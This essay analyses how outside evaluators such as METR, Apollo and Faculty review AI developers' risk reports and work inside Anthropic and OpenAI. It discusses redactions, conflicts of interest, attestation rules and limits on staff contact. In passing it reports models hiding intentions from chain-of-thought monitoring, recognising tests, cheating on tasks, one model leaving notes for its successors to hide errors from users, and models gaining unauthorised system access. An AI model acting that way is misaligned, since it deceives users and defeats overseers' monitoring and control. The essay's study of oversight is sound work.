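His last criticism is that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access, a pressure METR's investigators had acknowledged in their report on the Hugging Face attack. No checklist can do much about it. Every evaluator that wants to be invited back has the same motive, so disclosing it would look much the same in every report and would not help readers decide which reports to trust.

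### Which conflicts need more than disclosure

Disclosure works best for a definite fact that readers can weigh for themselves, and a past job is usually such a fact. If readers know that a researcher left OpenAI two years ago, they can check whether her part of a report is unusually kind or harsh. A ban on former employees would also exclude many of the few people with the necessary skills, because they learned those skills at AI companies. A former employee could instead stay out of any judgement on systems she helped to build. Similarly, when American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to an affected company may discuss the relevant recommendations but may not vote on them.

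A ban makes more sense than disclosure when the temptation is strong and easy to avoid. An evaluator who is negotiating a job with the company can stop negotiating until the report is out, or let a colleague take over. Readers who learn of the negotiations can do little with that information because they can't tell which sentences, if any, the evaluator softened. A ban also makes more sense for shares in the company under test, which Anthropic itself says evaluators should not hold, and for payments that depend on the result.

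An evaluator could go further and forbid its embedded staff to join any developer for a year after they leave the company. This would reduce the attraction of a future job and protect the trade secrets that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about. It would also make hiring harder, so the companies whose secrets it protects could reasonably be asked to contribute to a fund that pays staff during that year.

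| Conflict | What AEF-1 requires | Rule that would fit it better |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at the tested company or a direct rival | An answer on the checklist | Ban |
| Recent job at the tested company | No specific question | Disclosure, and no part in judging one's own past work |
| Job offer or talks during the evaluation | No specific question | Ban until the report is out |
| Rival's shares in the evaluator | Disclosure | Ban on control, disclosure of small stakes |
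| Donors' shares in AI companies | No specific question | Disclosure, and a limit on any one donor's share of the budget |
| Hope of being invited back | Nothing | Guaranteed access for a fixed term |

A ban on donors with AI shares would exclude much of the available money, because large endowments often hold shares in Google, Microsoft or Nvidia. An evaluator can instead ask its main donors to declare large stakes, and avoid relying on any one donor. It could adapt the financial auditors' rule of thumb for reliance on one client, which is 10% or 15% of fees.

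Evaluators will still hope to be invited back under either disclosure or a ban, because the developer controls the next invitation. Reuters quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a signatory of the letter who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, as saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The letter's protection against retaliation covers lawsuits and funding in particular, but a company can let an agreement expire without giving a reason. A multi-year contract would make evaluators less anxious about each report. The developer could also agree to explain publicly why it ended an evaluator's access early, much as the President must tell Congress why he dismissed the Pentagon's test director.

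## METR at Anthropic: from reviewing reports to working inside

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff were working inside the company. By then METR had been reading Anthropic's private documents for more than a year. Anthropic wrote reports on the dangers of its own models, and METR judged the evidence, the reasoning and sometimes the redactions. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

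| Review published | Subject | Anthropic's rights over the review | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Check before publication under a non-disclosure agreement | Risk low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Veto and redaction | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Veto and redaction | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
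| 20 October 2026 | Misaligned behaviour, in the August 2026 risk report | Veto and redaction | Risk low, with doubts about the method |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 risk report | Redaction of non-public information | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

Anthropic decided for itself how to respond to METR's objections. The reviews therefore give some idea of what an outside team can achieve by asking questions when it cannot compel answers.

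### The first review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model would act on its own against its developer's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe, for example by planting a hidden flaw in code or spoiling research on AI safety. They concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not negligible. They described the report as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's safety policy.

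METR received a draft on 20 August 2025. It could read the passages Anthropic planned to remove alongside the text that would replace them. Anthropic also gave it an unredacted internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence the company had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria for judging the redactions:

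- Scope: what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Justification: did METR accept the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- Balance: did the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
- Materiality: did anything Anthropic removed bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

Readers can't see redacted text, so it is especially useful for them to know whether it was material, meaning that it would have changed the reviewer's mind. METR found only two material redactions. One covered an estimate of how much more computing power Opus 4 took to train than an earlier model, adjusted for better methods. The other covered the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed with Anthropic that the details should stay private but persuaded the company to tell readers what kind of evidence it had shared. METR could not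 directly verify the computing estimates.

METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Developers can look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, but if training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model in this way. Anthropic first answered that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked again and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and the company revised parts of its report.

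To check Anthropic's answers without relying on the people who wrote them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is very little evidence, but the method is good and would be easy to repeat on a larger scale.

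An earlier draft of the review raised six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version raised three significant and nine minor ones. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without reasoning about them in writing, in which case Anthropic's tests would have missed the problem. But METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

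### Five redactions and two versions

The second review covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had cut five passages. Anthropic labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that one of those four passages contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. METR didn't object to any of the five cuts, but it thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

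The wrong label matters because the open letter that evaluators signed in September 2026 would allow a company to redact intellectual property but does not mention commercial sensitivity in general. Under those terms, Anthropic might have had to publish the mislabelled passage. An outsider would not have noticed the error, because only someone who has read the redacted text can check the label.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers eased one concern while raising another. One experiment had measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

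METR had two larger disagreements with Anthropic. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios in Anthropic's tests, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It also thought Anthropic had shown too little about the limits of what the model could do. METR contributed evidence from its own tasks, where it counted 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which the previous model did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

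METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is reasonable to use when judging a model after its release, but it does not yet exist when someone is deciding whether to release one.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues had been that Anthropic did not state in testable terms what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original. Readers can compare what Anthropic wrote before the criticism with what METR expected it to publish afterwards. Five months later, METR changed its own report on the Hugging Face attack in response to a company, but provided no such comparison.

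Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it allowed METR to say throughout that a review was under way, so the public would have noticed if it had never appeared. A visible veto is less harmful than a secret one because readers who know that a company has blocked a report can draw their own conclusions. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### A survey of sixteen employees

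The sharpest early disagreement was about a survey. Anthropic had claimed in a separate risk report in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research, particularly AI research. The model scored too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

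METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the problems with this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or zero. The survey's title mentioned the danger threshold at stake, and the table containing the crucial question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards lower answers.

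Five employees nevertheless gave higher answers. Three said the replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no evidence that the company had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The follow-up could only lower the result, because Anthropic did not check whether employees who gave low answers had also misunderstood the question. Ugaki's reported corrections to the dice before Midway had the same flaw.

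In its March review, METR wrote that all five changed their answers to negative. While working on the May review, it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR (2026) called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. The error was small, but it shows the value of a second review, because METR had repeated it in the first.

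METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's report did not establish this. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed this verdict but made no redactions.

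METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for instance if people still chose the direction while models did everything else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that by August the company had changed its threshold for automated AI research. It is unclear whether METR's objection influenced the change.

### The reviews of autumn 2026

METR reviewed two sections of the August report with very different amounts of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had agreed to do the review before the new terms of October, so Anthropic still had a veto five days after announcing that its embedded evaluators would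 not face one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarises the verdict as challenging the report's methodology but still affirming that the risk is low.

The other review drew on a much larger study. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the speed-up.

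On this basis, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of METR's study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

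Deep access mattered to this finding. thezvi argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still believe that progress had continued at its old rate apart from a single jump, but that data on unreleased models make this hard to maintain. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise makes it less likely that the finding was a product of their prior views.

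Anthropic then removed most of the evidence behind the study's conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

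The second reason is strong, because anyone who worries about the pace of AI development should not want to publish instructions for increasing it. But it would justify hiding nearly all the evidence on this subject. thezvi gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 1.3 to three times the earlier rate, which means Anthropic would make between about 16 months and three years of progress in a year. Readers would need the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted, to narrow that range or to know whether the acceleration would continue.

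It is also hard to know which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to go public, and a finding that its research was speeding up might attract investors but alarm regulators.

### What six METR staff may see and publish

By October 2026, METR staff had also stress-tested some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*. Under the new arrangement, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

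Anthropic still withholds from METR customers' data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their internal design). The first two restrictions are easy to justify, since METR rarely needs that information to judge a model. The case for withholding architecture is harder to make. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work with other companies, and says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason.

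In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do an unusually large amount of computation between one visible word fragment and the next. A model that did might be able to plan something without leaving a trace in its chain of thought. The answer depends partly on the model's architecture, so an evaluator who cannot see the design has to ask for an exception or take the company's word.

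The publication terms are much better than those of the November study, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can now demand redactions only in narrow categories the two sides agreed on in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

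If the categories prove broad enough in practice to include details of training and computing power, the company could remove from an embedded evaluator's report much the same evidence that it removed in November. METR could protest, but nobody has the job of deciding who is right, so the redaction would stand. A protest would still cause the company some embarrassment and, unlike the evaluator's private discomfort, show readers which missing evidence to ask about.

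METR accepted restrictions in return. It sorts sensitive information into six levels and keeps information at the most restricted level from most of its own staff (METR, 2026). The embedded team works under this restriction, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also leaves few people at METR who can tell the team's six members if they are becoming too trusting.

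### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, which CNA and Clubic describe.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may dispute this publicly | None |
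| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

New evaluators start with fewer rights while Anthropic checks whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report. In October it was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic said it would then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

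The order makes sense for secrecy, especially since a careless report on biological weapons could itself be dangerous. But it leaves an important subject weakly protected. In its May review, METR said it lacked expertise in chemical and biological weapons, and it did not review those sections. Readers therefore depend on SecureBio for this subject, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

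Anthropic could publish its criteria for promoting evaluators to a higher tier in advance, and decide whether SecureBio had met them before reading SecureBio's conclusions. Otherwise, a company that promotes an evaluator just after a favorable review will find it hard to prove that the two were unconnected.

### Accenture's Faculty

Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, bought Faculty earlier in 2026. Faculty's planned work includes red teaming, testing whether models behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. In October the partnership was still at an early stage and involved less access than METR had.

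Clubic reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it, but the company is paying Accenture for the first phase. Anthropic says the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work, which suggests it recognizes this problem.

But a public fund would not affect Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, which is probably the larger conflict of interest. American law lets a listed company pay its own auditor, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 it has barred the auditor from also selling the company many kinds of consulting.

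Some of Faculty's findings would be believable despite the conflict. If its red team gets a model to explain how to attack a power grid, Anthropic's engineers can reproduce the result, and Faculty has no commercial reason to invent a failure. A report of no failures is harder to trust, because readers can't tell whether the safeguards were strong or the team stopped early. Faculty could help by publishing how many hours it spent and which attacks it tried. Better still, Anthropic could give the same task to a second team that has no other business with Anthropic, and compare the results.

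### How far the bank examiner comparison holds

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, but it is a good one with respect to information. METR's long struggle to get complete transcripts from OpenAI shows how much an outsider can miss.

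METR has much less authority over Anthropic than American bank examiners have over banks. The law entitles examiners to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot choose a different examiner or end the visits. Regulators can also order a bank to change its behaviour. Anthropic chose METR, can decline to renew the arrangement, and has no duty to act on what METR finds.

METR has more freedom to publish its findings than bank examiners do, but it cannot enforce them. Examiners' findings about individual banks are normally confidential, so depositors and investors have to trust that the regulator is doing its job.

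Legal power has not always kept examiners independent either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim interviewed its staff and reported that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. He also reported that employees were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. One supervisor told him of seeing colleagues begin to side with the bank within three weeks of starting the job.

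The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 and stationed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and dismissed her in 2012, after about seven months, because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was true. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* used the recordings in a joint investigation in 2014. The recordings show how cautiously some examiners approached Goldman, but they don't establish why she lost her job.

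If Segarra's account is right, the pressure on her came from her own employer, not from Goldman, which could not have dismissed her. The same could happen at METR if an embedded researcher wanted to publish a harsh finding and METR's managers worried about losing their place at Anthropic. A promise by Anthropic not to retaliate would not protect the researcher from those managers. METR could protect its staff by letting any of the six publish a short dissent, subject only to the agreed redactions. It took a step in that direction in November, when it told readers that its team had disagreed about the acceleration.

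Deference can also come from a shared outlook, without any pressure. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say that METR is not truly independent of Anthropic because both have close ties to the AI safety movement. People with the same background may ask the same questions and neglect the same subjects. METR's verdicts in May and November do not suggest that it simply agrees with Anthropic. But METR wrote those reviews without embedded access, and McCandlish said that the November study was separate from the embedded programme. The reviews are therefore poor evidence of how six people will behave after a year of regular contact with the staff they assess.

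Rotation is a common remedy. If METR replaced two of the six every half-year, each would spend 18 months at Anthropic, and the team would always include a recent arrival. However, more people would learn Anthropic's secrets, and each newcomer would need weeks to get oriented.

### Can six people cover the company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He prefers the arrangement to nothing, but he thinks the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of procedure. Employee-like access also gives the six evaluators as much material as an employee receives, and they will leave much of it unread because they must also design their own tests. Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

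Anthropic's own figures support him. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Six people each reading 100 transcripts every working day would need about 60 years to read the 9.2 million.

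Sampling helps only with common problems. A random sample of 300 transcripts has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one transcript in 100, but about a 0.03% chance if the fault affects one in a million. The incidents Anthropic was looking for were far too rare to find this way.

The same episode suggests a better use for a small team, which is to prompt a company to check its own records. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which the models also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. METR had not yet read any of those transcripts, but its request had led someone at Anthropic to check whether the collection was complete.

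Six people can ask many such questions. They can find out how the company decides which transcripts to search, plant a few known cases to see whether the search finds them, and ask what happened to the last ten warnings that staff raised. This is closer to what bank examiners do, who test whether the bank would notice a bad loan instead of reading every loan file. A team that works this way still needs to read some of the raw material itself, or it will know only what the company's own systems can detect.

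## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

Evaluators working inside a company learn a lot from its staff, so it matters whether staff feel safe talking to them. In early October 2026, while OpenAI was still negotiating with the outside evaluators it had promised to admit, news broke that it had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research's terms restrict whom it may talk to and what it may publish from those conversations.

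### The dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources alleged that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

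Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. In a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and talking to METR was his job. He did not believe this explanation and thought OpenAI had dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

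Balesni had also helped investigate the attack. He wrote that the company told him in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied doing so.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, saying they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI models that are harder to monitor, and said that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email.

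OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). In these statements, OpenAI did not identify the information, who received it or which rule the researchers had broken.

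Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share something with it without permission. Staff can also follow a common practice that the written policy forbids, and if managers had tolerated it for months, dismissal without a warning would be harsh. OpenAI said it keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish the details. That doesn't explain why it would not give the details to the researchers, and Balesni had publicly invited OpenAI to write to them.

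All three worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. It did not stop, and in November it announced four assessors, including METR.

### Four assessors on different terms

OpenAI said the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each needed. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe the four tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes the announcement at length.

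| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors? | Selected models, relevant training data and records, monitoring systems, approved employees | Two reports |
| METR | What bad behaviour did OpenAI's own tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts from its training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
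| Transluce | Are OpenAI's tests of alignment after training good enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains, and how can OpenAI correct it? | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

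Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks and hopes to return for about eight more weeks in early 2027 to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

METR has the most freedom to choose its methods. It can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns, but only within one training run. It makes sense to look for bad behaviour in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for successful attempts, and the largest run probably matters most for future products. But an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the next model to cause trouble may also come from a smaller project. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI had agreed in principle to a second, broader assessment of its monitoring, but the two had not settled the assessment's scope.

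Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to outside assessment. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and OpenAI's engineers will use its findings to debug their training runs. This may well make the models safer, but the public may never hear about the faults Goodfire finds or OpenAI's repairs. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Because OpenAI is a possible buyer as well as a client, Goodfire may have an extra reason to stay on good terms with it.

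Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. But a company that can reject anyone without giving a reason could also keep out a critical former employee, who might know best where to look for problems. OpenAI could limit its vetting to security grounds and let assessors disclose how many people it turned away.

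### What Apollo can confirm or refute

Apollo has published the most detailed terms of the four. It will investigate "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training and controls meant to keep it, or a later model, acting as its developer intends. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives an example from OpenAI's research, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors from users.

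Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo Research will publish one report on the claim about training and another on the remaining three claims. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Each report will therefore include the questions the group could not assess.

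Apollo can see relevant code and datasets, and records of reinforcement learning that show a model's reasoning and rewards. It can also send prompts to versions of a model saved partway through training. But its access covers only the claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI, and OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically difficult.

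Three of the claims are that something does not happen, so they are much easier to refute than to confirm. One clear case of a model sabotaging a monitor would refute the claim about internal use. To confirm it, Apollo would need to examine nearly all of that use, or a sample that OpenAI had not chosen. If a model attempted subversion in five weeks out of 50 and Apollo examined ten weeks chosen at random, it would still have about a 31% chance of missing all five, and nobody could calculate the chance if OpenAI chose the weeks instead.

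EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a similar criticism from researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, who said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

The claim about tests is also weak because Apollo and OpenAI had already found in joint research that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated, so a model that behaves well under red teaming might not do so elsewhere. The claim about detection is probably the easiest to test, since Apollo could run known examples of suspicious reasoning through OpenAI's monitors and count how many the monitors miss.

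OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This is a clear improvement on the terms in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's whole post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The word "simply" still leaves some room for dispute, because evidence of a serious flaw in training is likely to be both unfavourable and confidential. Apollo would have to argue about OpenAI's motive, which it cannot observe.

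Apollo could instead compare how OpenAI treats similar evidence. If OpenAI lets Apollo publish reward records that show good behaviour but removes the same kind of records when they show bad behaviour, confidentiality is a poor explanation for the removals. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, so it should be able to report such a pattern.

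### The attestation rule

The strictest of Apollo's published terms bars it from publishing information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off one of the monitors for three days in September. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitor's logs and, if it finds one, publish the finding with the logs as evidence. If the logs are outside its agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can tell readers that it could not obtain an attestation and that its conclusion about monitoring is weaker as a result.

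The rule has benefits. Employees misremember, repeat gossip and confuse one version of a model with another. An engineer who says a monitor was "off" may not know that a second monitor was running in its place. When OpenAI has to attest to a statement, somebody has to check it, and the company becomes responsible for it. The rule also gives OpenAI a chance to notice that an employee has revealed a trade secret in passing, although it would already catch most of those when exercising its right to redact confidential information.

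But official answers can also be wrong. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, the company initially said it had done a negligible amount of a risky kind of training, then checked again and found that the amount might not have been negligible. METR also interviewed an employee who had not seen the official answers, to compare the two accounts. Such an interview is most useful when the accounts conflict, but a company is then least likely to attest to the employee's version. At OpenAI, Apollo could still use such an interview privately to decide what to investigate next, but it could publish the contradiction only if it found other evidence.

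Readers will find it hard to interpret a refusal. OpenAI should refuse to attest to a false statement, but it might also refuse to attest to a true one that is secret or embarrassing. Suppose half the statements Apollo submits are true. A frank company attests to 90% of the true statements and a guarded company attests to 20%, while neither attests to any false ones.

| Type of company | Refusals in 40 requests | Chance that a refused statement is true |
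|---|---|---|
| Frank | 22 | About 9% |
| Guarded | 36 | About 44% |

A refusal is good evidence that the employee was mistaken if the company is frank, but almost no evidence if the company is guarded. A reader who hears of a single refusal cannot tell which kind of company made it, so Apollo should publish how many attestations it asked for and how many it received. The right to report refusals already seems to allow this.

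OpenAI could also give more informative answers by confirming a statement, denying it, or declining to answer for a stated reason such as security. A denial would carry some risk for the company because documents might later prove it false, whereas refusing without a reason doesn't commit it to any claim.

Financial auditors have a firmer version of this arrangement. They ask a company's managers to confirm important facts in writing, to supplement other evidence. If the managers refuse, the auditor normally withdraws or declines to give an opinion on the accounts, which can cause the company serious trouble with investors and lenders. Apollo can report a refusal so that readers know something is missing, but this gives OpenAI much less reason to answer. Apollo could increase the pressure by announcing in advance that it will not endorse any claim for which OpenAI has declined to provide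 a material attestation.

OpenAI's lawyers may have their own reasons to refuse. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents of "loss of control". A formal attestation that a monitor had failed could become evidence in that case. The company might therefore decline to confirm true statements that it would otherwise be willing to discuss, which would make a refusal even harder to interpret.

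### Employees who speak to evaluators

Apollo can talk only to employees on a list that OpenAI draws up, although it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae reports that follow-up questions on confidential matters also go through OpenAI.

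A written list can protect the employees on it, because they can prove that OpenAI allowed the conversation. Korbak and Balesni said they lost their jobs over contacts they thought the company had authorised. But the list does not settle what employees may say, so someone on it could still be accused of revealing too much. The duty to inform OpenAI makes it almost impossible for anyone not on the list to give a private warning.

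The attestation rule can also expose a source. If only four people know that a monitor was off, and one of them is on the approved list, OpenAI can infer fairly clearly who mentioned it when Apollo asks to confirm the story. Apollo could make the source harder to identify by sending requests in batches drawn from several interviews and including facts it had already learned from documents. That would take extra work, and it would not hide the source of a very unusual fact.

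Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the three researchers or to outside groups. The post appears in a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva (2026). OpenAI disputed his account, and there is no public evidence of such searches. The fear alone could still affect Apollo's work, because employees who are unsure of the rules can stay safe by saying very little.

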